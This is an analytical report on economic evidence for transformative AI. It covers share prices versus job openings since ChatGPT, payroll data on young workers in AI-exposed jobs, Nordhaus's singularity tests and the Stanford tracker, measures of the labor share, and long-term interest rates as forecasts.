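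Companies are also investing more now than they did during the earlier boom. Horwich reports that free cash flow has fallen sharply relative to corporate value since 2023, and cites Heathcote's observation that the fall coincides with the surge in spending on AI data centers. In the leverage example, if companies raised investment from $6 to $9 while profits rose to $18, shareholders would receive $9 instead of $12. Payouts would rise by half instead of doubling, and any further rise in share prices would have to come from what investors expect the new data centers to earn.

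## Share prices and job openings since the release of ChatGPT

The boom that Greenwald and colleagues studied took almost three decades. Since 2022, a similar gap between share prices and job openings has opened much faster.

### The chart

In autumn 2025, a chart of the S&P 500 and US job openings circulated on Facebook, LinkedIn and X, according to Deseret News' *Has ChatGPT irreversibly altered the American economy?* (2025). The S&P 500 is an index of the share prices of about 500 large US companies, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates job openings from a monthly survey of employers. The two lines rise and fall together for about two decades, then diverge around the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

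The journalist Derek Thompson brought the chart to a wider audience in *Is This the New ‘Scariest Chart in the World’?* (2025). He confirmed that the index had risen by about 75% since late 2022 while job openings had fallen by about a third. But he thought the chart was misleading, because other forces explained most of the fall in openings.

The table brings both series up to late 2026.

| | S&P 500 | Job openings |
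|---|---|---|
| March 2022 (openings peak) | about 4,540 | 12.1 million |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 4,080 | about 10.7 million |
| August–September 2025 (before the chart spread) | 6,688 | 7.2 million |
| December 2025 (openings low) | about 6,930 | 6.5 million |
| Latest (October openings, December 4 close) | 7,302 | 7.7 million |

Between the release of ChatGPT and late 2026, the S&P 500 rose 79% and U.S. job openings fell 28%. The latest openings figure comes from EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026), and the latest close from 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026).

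The gap has narrowed over the past year. Openings have risen 19% from their low, while the index has gained about 5%. Some of the jobs that AI seems most likely to replace led the latest increase. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports 162,000 more openings in finance and insurance in October and 108,000 more in professional and business services. Together these exceed the economy-wide net increase of 214,000.

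However, the hiring rate stayed at 3.4% of employment in October, and payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, according to the Associated Press article *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

### Why openings fell

Job openings peaked eight months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By the release, they had fallen by about 1.4 million, a quarter of the 5.6 million drop from the peak to the low.

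Job openings peaked in the month the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates to bring down inflation. It raised them 11 times by July 2023 (Smith, 2025, *Since ChatGPT launched, job openings are down 30%*). Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so companies invest less and need fewer new staff. Thompson considers the rate increases the main reason openings fell, and also blames tariffs and tighter immigration policy. Tighter immigration policy explains the fall less well, because a shortage of workers would normally leave more jobs unfilled.

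The starting level was also unusually high because employers were competing for staff after the pandemic. In March 2022, 7.5% of all jobs were vacant. Irwin reports rates of 4.8% in January 2021 and 4.6% in October 2026, so most of the fall reversed a temporary surge. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists found job seekers and vacancies were badly matched when ChatGPT arrived, with severe worker shortages in some sectors and far too many applicants in others.

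Thompson tested the AI explanation by asking Preston Mui, an economist at the research group Employ America, to break down the fall in openings by sector. If AI were responsible, the information sector, which includes many software companies, should have lost the most. It had the smallest decline, while manufacturing, construction and energy extraction had the largest. Those industries depend heavily on borrowing and are vulnerable to tariffs.

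This test is weaker than it looks because it sorts jobs by industry rather than occupation. The information sector also includes film studios and phone companies, while many programmers work for banks or consultancies. *How Generative AI is Disrupting the Relationship* (2026), by the labor-market data firm Chmura, tracks job advertisements by occupation. Advertisements for software developers in June 2026 were 63% below their December 2022 level. Advertisements across all occupations had fallen by about 36% by the end of 2025. Advertisements for developers have fallen more than most, but technology companies had also hired unusually heavily during the pandemic, and Chmura doesn't attribute the whole decline to AI.

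### Why share prices rose

Interest rates alone cannot explain the gap, because higher rates normally push share prices down. AI is the obvious candidate for what else lifted the index. JPMorgan estimated that AI-related shares had accounted for 75% of the index's returns and 80% of its earnings growth since November 2022. According to Smith, 30 AI-related companies made up about 44% of the index's value by autumn 2025.

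These figures imply that the other companies gained roughly 24%, or 7% to 8% a year. Without the AI companies, the upper line on the chart would have climbed at a fairly ordinary pace. If the index rose from 100 to 175, AI-related companies account for 56 points of the gain and end at 77 points (44% of 175), so they started at about 21. The rest rose from about 79 to 98.

The starting date also makes the index's gain look larger. Bankrate's *Don’t fall for economic chart slop on social media* points out that share prices hit bottom on October 12, 2022, and had risen almost 8% by the end of that month, before ChatGPT was released. From its previous peak in January 2022 to December 2026, the index gained 52%, or about 9% a year.

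A cleaner comparison uses share values and employment at the same companies. *AI Enthusiasm Is Driving a Jobless Stock Market Boom* (2026), by Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce data from online professional profiles, found that the S&P 500 rose about 86% between the start of 2023 and April 2026 while its member companies' US employment fell. Their employment abroad barely grew, so they had not simply moved jobs overseas. Nvidia's market value per employee rose from $16 million to more than $100 million.

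Even here, the rise in share values and the fall in employment may have separate causes. Nvidia's value rose because other companies bought its chips, which did not require it to replace any of its own staff. Revelio Labs found that companies with more AI-related job descriptions were worth more per employee, but technology companies have long had high values per employee and employ more people who work on AI.

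Share prices can rise because the job market is weak. The S&P 500 closed at a record in August 2026 after unexpected job losses made an interest rate increase less likely, according to The Straits Times' *S&P closes at record high as soft jobs report eases rate-hike concerns* (2026).

### Earlier breaks

Thompson found no comparable divergence in the official job openings survey, which goes back only to the end of 2000. Share prices and openings had moved in opposite directions for shorter periods. In 2009, share prices began recovering in March, while openings kept falling until July. In 2019, the S&P 500 gained 29% while openings fell by about a tenth.

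A longer gap opened before the survey began, between 1988 and 1991, when the Conference Board's index of newspaper help-wanted advertisements fell by about 40% while the S&P 500 rose by about 40% on yearly averages. No transformative technology followed within a few years. The current gap has lasted longer, but one or two cases are too few to show how often such gaps open for ordinary reasons.

The chart also makes the earlier match between share prices and job openings look closer than it was. It plots them on separate scales, and its author can adjust either scale until the lines meet. Over long periods, share prices rise with inflation and profits, while openings depend mostly on the size of the workforce and the state of the economy, so the lines were always likely to separate.

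### Comparing workers by AI exposure

Recessions, interest rate increases and pandemics affect the whole job market. Researchers can remove part of that effect by comparing workers in jobs with high and low AI exposure over the same months. AI exposure measures how many of a job's tasks current AI could do.

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which updates a study they first released in August 2025. It uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, for firms that stayed in the sample every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month.

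Their main exposure measure comes from ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. A job with ten equally important tasks, three scoring 1, four scoring 0.5 and three scoring 0, has an exposure of 0.5. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and followed employment in each group.

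The study found no sign of widespread job losses across all ages. Employment in the sample grew about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

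Companies reduced their number of young employees mostly by hiring fewer rather than by dismissing those they had. Base pay hardly changed, although the data exclude bonuses and shares. The declines were largest in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, according to usage records for Anthropic's model Claude. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it as an aid.

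Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge learned from books than knowledge gained from experience. If so, AI would compete with recent graduates and make their senior colleagues more productive.

### The monthly dashboard

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026) now tracks the same payroll data every month. In it, Richardson reported for ADP that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of decline. The yearly decline in June was 4.3%. For workers of all ages, employment grew 0.1% in highly exposed occupations and 1.1% in the least exposed.

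In 2026, job openings recovered from their December low, while the employment shortfall for young workers in jobs exposed to AI widened until at least June.

### The dispute over the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused. Critics have raised several other explanations.

Employment in more and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, so the later gap might continue or reverse an earlier movement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. Those occupations have since fallen below it.

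Higher interest rates may have hurt technology, finance and consulting, which employ many people in jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained after they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates and after they excluded technology firms and computer occupations. They also note that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

The gap's continued widening is weaker evidence than it seems, because a one-time cut in hiring could produce it. Workers stay in the 22-to-25 age group for four years, so if a company cut graduate hiring in 2023 and kept it at the lower level, its young workforce would shrink gradually until about 2027. If the gap keeps growing well beyond 2027, a one-time cut will no longer explain it.

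The main exposure ratings describe what a language model could do in principle, not what employers use it for. The gap also appears with several alternative measures. But these tend to give high scores to the same kinds of office work, so something else that affected office jobs could still explain the gap.

The gap shrinks in comparisons of occupations with similar education levels. This adjustment removes a false effect if graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, but it removes part of AI's real effect if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college. The data cannot show which is the case.

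ADP's customers in the study are larger than typical firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. The gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that after they improved their data, the result of one important check pointed in the same direction but depended more on how they ran it. The check compares exposed and less exposed workers at the same company in the same month, so that a company-wide hiring freeze cancels out.

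Earlier versions of the study used this method for their headline declines of 13% and then 16%. The 19% figure comes from the simple comparison, so reading the three numbers as a trend overstates how fast the gap has grown.

Other 2026 research is divided. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Tucker at the US Census Bureau, who found broadly similar patterns by age and industry in government records. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey and found that unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 did not rise significantly compared with previous summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the unemployment rate nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase.

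Both sets of results could be correct. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and becomes a sales representative instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower, but the graduate isn't unemployed. This would be a loss for the graduate, but a much smaller change in the economy than AI making young workers unemployable. The household survey also covers relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest effect.

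### Which measure would give the best warning

Data on job openings come out about five weeks after the month ends, and companies can cut openings before they cut anything else. But openings react to almost everything that affects the economy, and the current fall began before the release of ChatGPT, its supposed cause. AI may also distort the data directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Wiles and Horton (2025) as finding that AI can lead employers to post jobs they are less likely to fill.

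Wages probably move too late to be a leading indicator. In the payroll data, base pay changed little over more than three years, even for the group whose employment fell most. Average pay can also mislead when companies stop hiring beginners, because the remaining staff are more senior and earn more. Advertised pay for new jobs avoids part of this problem and differs more clearly between occupations. Chmura found that it rose about 36% for AI and data center occupations between December 2022 and June 2026, but only 12% for software developers, which matched inflation.

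Employment of young workers by AI exposure looks like the best of the three measures. It updates monthly, and comparing groups removes much of the influence of the wider economy. Hiring would be better still because it changes before total employment does. The main weakness is that the payroll data Brynjolfsson and colleagues use go back only to 2018, and the pandemic disrupted much of the period before ChatGPT. Nobody knows how often similar gaps opened in earlier decades for reasons unrelated to new technology.

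Even if AI certainly caused the gap, it would be only modest evidence that transformative AI is approaching, because tools that handle junior office work could produce it without ever doing most other jobs. The evidence would be much stronger if the gap spread to experienced workers and total employment in exposed occupations fell steadily. Experienced workers still showed no comparable gap in June 2026. Richardson reported that total employment in highly exposed occupations fell only 0.2% in the year to June, before the slight rise in the July figures.

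## Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity and the Stanford tracker

Payroll records can show AI changing particular jobs, but transformative AI would change the whole economy and should eventually show up in national statistics on growth, investment and income. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus worked out which statistics should move and in which direction. He revised the tests in a 2017 version and published the final article in 2021. In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched a monthly tracker that builds on them.

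An economic singularity is a point after which growth keeps speeding up because machines improve and multiply without needing more people. Nordhaus dates it to the year in which growth passes 20%, a lower threshold than the 30% that some economists require for transformative AI.

### Why growth might take off

Nordhaus calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, yet US productivity growth slowed after 1970. Cheaper computing alone does not ensure faster growth, because production also needs labor, energy and materials. Growth depends on how easily computers and software, which he calls information capital, can replace those inputs.

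In his model, people invest a fixed share of output in information capital, which improves at a steady rate. Output then grows according to

growth of output = capital share × growth of effective capital + labor share × growth of labor

Suppose effective capital, which counts both the amount of equipment and its quality, grows 10% a year while the workforce stays the same size. Output grows 4% a year if the capital share is 40%, and 8% if it is 80%. The extra output at the higher share pays for more equipment, so capital grows faster too. If the capital share falls toward zero instead, better computers eventually make no difference to growth.

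Nordhaus simulated an economy in which capital improves by 10% a year and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1.25. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. Labor's share of income shrank toward zero, but wage growth accelerated, reaching 200% a year in year 80, because total output grew so quickly.

### The formula behind the capital share test

Whether the capital share rises or falls as capital accumulates depends on σ. The standard production function with a constant σ is

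Y = [a K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, K is effective capital, L is labor, and a is a constant that sets how heavily production relies on capital. In a competitive economy, each input earns what its last unit adds to output. Capital therefore earns a return of a(Y/K)^(1/σ) per unit, and labor earns a wage of (1−a)(Y/L)^(1/σ). Multiplying each by the quantity used, and dividing one by the other, gives

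capital share / labor share = [a / (1−a)] × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose capital receives 40% of income, so the ratio of capital income to labor income is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67, and capital per worker rises tenfold. If σ is 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.58 to 1.06, and the capital share rises to about 51%. If σ is 0.8, the exponent is −0.25, the ratio falls to 0.37, and the capital share falls to about 27%.

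Owners have ten times as much capital in both cases, but each unit earns less relative to wages because capital is less scarce. Owners' total income still rises relative to workers' when σ is 1.25, because the relative return falls by only 84%, but it drops when σ is 0.8 and the return falls by 94%.

| σ | Capital share after a tenfold rise in capital per worker | Rise in capital per worker that takes the share from 40% to 80% |
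|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 27% | None, because the share falls |
| 1 | 40% | None, because the share never changes |
| 1.25 | 51% | About 7,800-fold |
| 2 | 68% | 36-fold |
| 5 | 81% | 9-fold |

Nordhaus concluded that the elasticity of substitution (σ) for the whole economy is close to 1, and that the data cannot establish whether it is above or below 1. Information capital seems to replace other inputs more easily, with an elasticity above 1, although the elasticity for computer equipment may have fallen below 1 since 2000.

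Past estimates of σ may also be a poor guide to the future, because they describe machines that took over parts of jobs. A system that could do a whole job would be a much closer substitute for a worker. If AI raised σ from 1.25 to 5, the capital share could double to 80% with a ninefold rise in capital per worker, rather than a several-thousandfold rise.

### The six tests

The table lists the six tests from the 2017 version. The Stanford lab attributes the same six to the 2021 article. Some of the figures come from the 2015 paper.

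| Sign of a coming singularity | What Nordhaus found for the US | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | Close to 1, on an uncertain side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital share rises | Up almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | It grew 0.2% a year more slowly than output from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
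| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% of private assets in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Statistics miss a lot of productivity growth | No broad speed-up in the industries that use information technology | Negative |

With his last test, Nordhaus addressed the argument by Silicon Valley economists that official figures overlook the value of new technology. He reasoned that if companies' computers were improving faster than statisticians recorded, the industries using them would look unusually productive, but they did not. He estimated in 2015 that free internet services gave US consumers about $135 billion a year in unrecorded value, or 0.7% of GDP. Leaving this out would have lowered measured productivity growth by only 0.04 percentage points a year over two decades.

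In the 2015 paper, Nordhaus used two other tests in place of σ and unrecorded productivity. He looked for an accelerating fall in the price of capital goods and for faster wage growth, and found neither. Real hourly pay grew 2.0% a year in the 1990s but 1.1% a year from 2000 to 2013. He concluded in both papers that a singularity was not near.

### Extrapolating the capital share

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time the capital share passes 80%. The US capital share was around 40% in 2015 and had been rising by 0.47 points a year since 2000. At that rate it would take about 85 more years to reach 80%, so he put the date at 2100, give or take 20 years depending on the period used to estimate the trend.

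Newer data barely change this date. In Bureau of Labor Statistics data for nonfarm business, the share of income not going to labor rose from 36.1% in early 2000 to 47.2% in the second quarter of 2026, or 0.42 points a year. At that rate, it would reach 80% in about 2104. But the share rose by roughly 1.7 points in the final year of that period, and at that pace it would reach 80% in the mid-2040s. Much of that year's rise probably came from a temporary rise in inflation.

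Extrapolating a straight line is also a poor way to forecast an acceleration. In Nordhaus's model, the capital share rises faster when capital grows faster. With σ at 1.25, a capital share of 60% and effective capital per worker growing 25% a year, the share would rise 1.2 points a year, more than twice the pace he extrapolated. The slow trend shows that the process had not started by 2015, but it is little help in predicting when it might start.

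The 80% marker also depends on the simulation's assumptions. By the growth equation, an 80% capital share produces 20% growth only if effective capital is growing 25% a year. If effective capital grows more slowly, the capital share could pass 80% while economic growth stays fairly ordinary.

A bigger difficulty is that the capital share has risen too fast for Nordhaus's mechanism to explain. Output per hour has grown by about 2% a year, and capital has grown slightly more slowly than output, so effective capital per hour has grown by 2% a year at most. With σ at 1.25, the formula predicts a rise in the capital share of about 0.1 percentage points a year, but the actual rise was almost five times as large. For the formula alone to produce the actual rise, σ would have to be about 50, far above any serious estimate.

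Most of the rise must therefore have come from something else, such as machines taking over new tasks, higher markups or changes in accounting. Nordhaus accepts that economists do not understand the rise well enough to link it to information technology. The test was positive, but probably for reasons that do not signal a singularity.

Participants in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the article, also had mixed views. One commenter accepted slow productivity growth and slow trends in capital as evidence against an early singularity, but thought Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about what technological change would look like.

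### A smaller share can mean higher wages

Wages rise in Nordhaus's simulation even as labor's share of income falls, and Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that the same has already happened in the United States. Their starting point is that

hourly wage = labor share × output per hour

If workers produce $100 an hour and receive 60% of it, they earn $60. If automation cuts their share to 57% but raises output per hour to $110, they earn $62.70.

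Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling every input doubles output, the labor share that gives workers the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. When the actual share is above that level, further automation raises wages while reducing labor's share. They estimate that the share is above that level in all twelve rich countries they studied. For the United States, a 1% fall in the labor share, such as from 60% to 59.4%, goes with a 2.4% rise in the average wage. The falling labor share accounts for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

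The theorem is more secure than these estimates. The formula behind them uses the logarithm of capital per hour, so the result depends on the unit of measurement. The US estimate corresponds to between $150 and $200 of capital per hour worked. Measuring capital in hundreds of dollars, with the same σ, would give a loss of about 0.7% instead of the 2.4% gain.

The result also assumes that technology or investment caused the fall in the labor share. Autor and Kausik note that if companies gained market power instead, wages would fall with no gain in output to make up for it. Even if workers gained on average, those in some industries could lose, and inequality would grow because few people own much capital.

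Transformative AI could therefore run its full course without wages falling, so waiting for them to fall could mean missing it. The paper's estimates of σ, 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other eleven countries, also weaken the capital share test. If σ is below 1, building more data centers would on its own lower the capital share, and any rise would have to come from machines taking over tasks or from a change in σ.

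### Isolating AI's share of income

In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken considers a falling labor share the surefire marker that companies are adopting AI agents. He reasons that agents are almost perfect substitutes for workers in some occupations, which raises σ for the economy as a whole, and that the price of using them is falling quickly. He therefore expects companies to increase their use of AI by a larger percentage than its price falls, which would shift income from labor to capital.

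Prakken finds this has not happened yet. Official figures divide workers' pay by the total value of output, which includes taxes on production and imports. Prakken leaves out these taxes because neither workers nor owners receive the money.

Suppose a company's output sells for $100, of which workers receive $55, owners $35 and the government $10. The official labor share is 55%, while Prakken's, which leaves out the government's $10, is 55 / 90 = 61%. If a new tariff adds $3 to the price, the official share falls to 53.4%, but Prakken's stays the same because workers and owners still receive $55 and $35. This difference matters because tariff revenue has surged recently. On Prakken's measure, the labor share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022 and did not fall again between the release of ChatGPT and the first quarter of 2026.

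His data end just before the record low in the second quarter, and taxes cannot explain a drop caused by higher oil profits. Still, his data give one more reason to doubt that AI caused the recent fall in the official series. Prakken suggests that the long decline before 2022 reflected early forms of the same technology, but he offers no evidence that separates this from other possible causes. The measure fell eight points before AI agents existed, so it is not a reliable marker of them.

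One way around this problem is to measure income from AI alone. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) propose two main measures of how far AI has spread. The first is the AI capital income share, or the share of income that goes to the owners of AI systems, and the second is how quickly the rental price of AI capital changes. Oil profits, housing and tariffs would have much less effect on these measures than on the total capital share.

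The two are most useful together, because they would show whether AI replaces other inputs easily. If the price of renting AI systems halves and companies use 1.5 times as much, they spend 25% less on AI, and its share of income tends to shrink. If they use three times as much, they spend 50% more, and its share tends to grow. Nordhaus likewise concluded that computers could dominate the economy only if their use grew faster than their price fell.

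Bontadini and colleagues warn that existing accounts measure both quantities badly, partly because companies get AI through the cloud. A bank that buys servers to run an AI model records an investment, but one that rents the same computing from a cloud provider normally records a running cost. The income from the rented servers then appears in the provider's accounts, mixed with income from its other services. The AI capital income share is a good indicator in principle, but forecasters can't readily use it yet.

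### The Stanford Transformation Tracker

The Stanford lab introduced its tracker in June 2026 as the Takeoff Tracker and renamed it within weeks. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) lists 12 US indicators and rates how far each points toward explosive growth driven by AI. The ratings for July 1, 2026 were:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital share; software and research as a share of business assets |
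| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; growth of output per hour; growth of total factor productivity (output relative to labor and capital combined); growth of energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

No indicator had the lowest rating, "contradictory evidence". The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation overall.

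Half of the indicators pointed toward transformation, but the two rated strong closely resemble the two tests that Nordhaus found positive in 2015. Productivity growth, which failed his test, still shows no break.

Other research supports the neutral ratings. A July 2026 note from the Federal Reserve (2026) found limited signs of broad transformation in output and jobs data. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had little effect on productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI.

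The lab dropped three of Nordhaus's tests. It considers σ and unrecorded productivity too hard to measure regularly. It also thinks the capital-output ratio could move either way, because output per machine would keep rising if machines improved quickly enough. Nordhaus's equations support this objection. Output per unit of ordinary capital rises without limit as his economy approaches the singularity, so the ratio falls. His prediction of a rising ratio applies only to capital adjusted for quality, and official statistics make that adjustment imperfectly.

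The supply-chain measures, the most distinctive addition, count how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital, including the owners of its suppliers. Suppose a $100 device contains $40 of parts. If the manufacturer splits its $60 equally between workers and owners, and the parts makers do the same with their $40, capital's share along the chain is 50%. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make more machines with no paid labor, which is the loop that drives growth in Nordhaus's model. The share for electronics is flat or falling slightly.

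### What the "strong evidence" rating measures

The tracker's method explains much of the capital share's rating. For most indicators, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data from 1997 to 2019 and measures how far, and for how long, the indicator strayed from it. It then simulates thousands of possible paths for the years after 2019, centered on the trend's value in 2010 rather than on a continuation of the trend. An indicator counts as mild evidence if its average over the past year is above at least 80% of the simulated values, and as strong evidence if it is above at least 95%.

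An indicator that has risen by 0.4 points a year since the 1990s for reasons unrelated to AI would be 6.4 points above its 2010 level by 2026. If the simulated paths typically stray about one point from that level, the bar for strong evidence is about 1.6 points above it, and the indicator would have cleared it in 2015. It would keep its strong rating despite only following its old trend. If the lab compared it with a continuation of that trend instead, the rating would be neutral.

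The lab chose this approach because it treats the persistence of a trend as evidence. If computers have been replacing labor gradually since the 1990s, comparing the capital share with its own rising trend would hide the process. The approach also prevents an indicator that was falling before 2019 from getting a high rating merely by falling more slowly. But it measures how far the economy has moved since 2010 without showing whether AI caused the change.

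The older trend is the better explanation for the capital share. The lab describes the share as continuing its historical rise, most of which came before the release of ChatGPT. The other strong rating, for software and research, also reflects a long-running rise. Both would probably have earned strong ratings if the lab had run the same test before generative AI existed.

The number of raised ratings is similarly hard to interpret. If nothing had changed since 2010, about 20% of the 12 indicators, or two or three, would still be rated mild or strong by chance. Six is more than chance would usually produce, even allowing for overlap between some indicators. But the growth of the software industry since 2010 could explain several of the six even if no singularity is approaching.

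### An early warning or a confirmation

The lab says its tracker uses direct measures of economic impact rather than "more leading, speculative indicators". These measures should eventually show the effects of AI, but possibly only once the transformation is under way. In Nordhaus's simulated model, the capital share moves before growth becomes explosive, but its long rise in the real economy has given no useful warning.

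The neutral indicators may therefore be the ones to watch. If productivity growth or capital's share along the electronics supply chain moved to strong evidence, a long trend would be a much less likely explanation. Because the tracker uses yearly averages, such a change would appear some months late, but a single unusual quarter would not cause a false alarm.

Real interest rates are the main exception to the lab's preference for direct measures, because they depend partly on what people expect. They are also the only indicator whose rating changed between the tracker's launch version and July 1, when the lab raised it from neutral to mild. The lab did not change the note for this indicator, which describes rates as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range.

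## Long-term interest rates as a forecast of transformative AI

Long-term interest rates may reveal whether investors expect transformative AI, because expectations affect rates. In January 2023, *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish 2023) pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. If the efficient market hypothesis (EMH) is right and prices already reflect the information investors have, these low rates suggest that transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years. Otherwise, investors are badly underestimating how soon it will arrive.

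Chow, Halperin and Mazlish turned the essay into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), and have since revised it under a new title. They consider two extreme outcomes, one in which AI pushes world economic growth above 30% a year and one in which it causes human extinction.

### Why a boom and an extinction would both raise rates

The real interest rate balances the amount people want to save against the amount others want to borrow. People have little reason to save today if they expect to be ten times richer in 20 years, or if they expect humanity to be extinct by then, with no heirs left to use the money. If many people hold either expectation, savings become scarce and borrowers have to offer a higher rate to attract them.

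The standard formula is

real interest rate = ρ + δ + γ × g

Here ρ is impatience (how much people prefer spending now to spending later), δ is the yearly risk of death, g is the growth of consumption per person, and γ is risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of an extra dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

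With impatience of 1%, no risk of death and γ of 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% raises the rate to 31%, far above anything on record in advanced economies. If growth stays at 2% but the risk of extinction is 5% a year, the rate is 8%.

### What a low yield rules out

Investors are rarely certain about the future, so it is useful to ask how much a chance of transformative AI would raise yields. Suppose growth is 2% a year but may jump to 30% after year 15 and stay there. Without the jump, $100 due in 30 years, adjusted for inflation, is worth about $41 today. If investors are sure of the jump, they expect people to become 90 times richer between years 15 and 30. An extra $100 would then matter so little that investors would pay only 61 cents for it today.

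Investors who are unsure pay the average of the two prices, weighted by how likely they think each future is.

| Chance of the jump | Price today of $100 due in 30 years | 10-year yield | 20-year yield | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40.66 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | $36.65 | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.35% |
| 20% | $32.65 | 3.0% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| 50% | $20.63 | 3.0% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| 100% | $0.61 | 3.0% | 10.0% | 17.0% |

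If the 30-year yield would be 3% without transformative AI and 17% with it, a 50% chance of transformative AI gives a yield of about 5.3%, well below the 10% midpoint. That chance halves the bond's price, which adds only 2.3 percentage points to the annual yield over 30 years. A 10% chance adds about a third of a point, which many ordinary events could also do. Low yields therefore rule out confidence in short timelines, but they are compatible with a modest probability of transformative AI.

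Expected extinction gives almost the same figures as an expected boom, because a bond is worth nothing if nobody is alive to collect on it. A 50% chance of extinction within 30 years also produces a 30-year yield of 5.3%. A high yield therefore could not show whether investors expected a boom or extinction.

Ten-year yields are a better test of very short timelines. If the jump came after year 5 instead of year 15, a 50% chance of it would raise the 10-year yield to 7.7% and leave the 30-year yield at 5.3%. A 10% chance would raise the 10-year yield to 3.8%.

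Some forecasters have drawn stronger conclusions from low rates than this arithmetic allows. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited a one-year real rate of 1.2% as evidence against AGI within 20 years, but that rate depends on what people expect over the next year and has almost no bearing on the 2040s. The essay also cited a more relevant 30-year real rate of 1.6%. But a one-in-five chance of the jump adds only 0.7 points in the example, so a low 30-year rate cannot by itself support a probability below 1%.

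### Evidence that growth raises interest rates

The argument depends on real interest rates rising with expected growth in practice as well as in theory. Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship, which Chow and colleagues think is partly because of poor measurement. Most bonds pay fixed amounts of money, so researchers have to subtract expected inflation from their yields to get real interest rates, and many assumed that recent inflation would continue. In September 2023, US inflation over the previous year was 3.7%, but professional forecasters expected only 2.7% for the year ahead. Using the past figure would have made the real interest rate look one percentage point too low.

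Short-term rates are also misleading because central banks raise them to slow the economy, which links high rates to low growth. Over long periods, prices and wages have time to adjust, so the effect of growth on rates should dominate.

For the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, Chow and colleagues compared the yields on inflation-linked government bonds, such as TIPS in the US, with economic growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. Higher yields were associated with faster growth. Based on this pattern, the US 10-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 would have implied growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and the UK's rate of −0.2% would have implied 0.7%.

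The evidence is weaker than the number of data points suggests because the periods overlap and growth in the four countries tends to rise and fall together. Aging populations and other slow changes also affected interest rates during those years.

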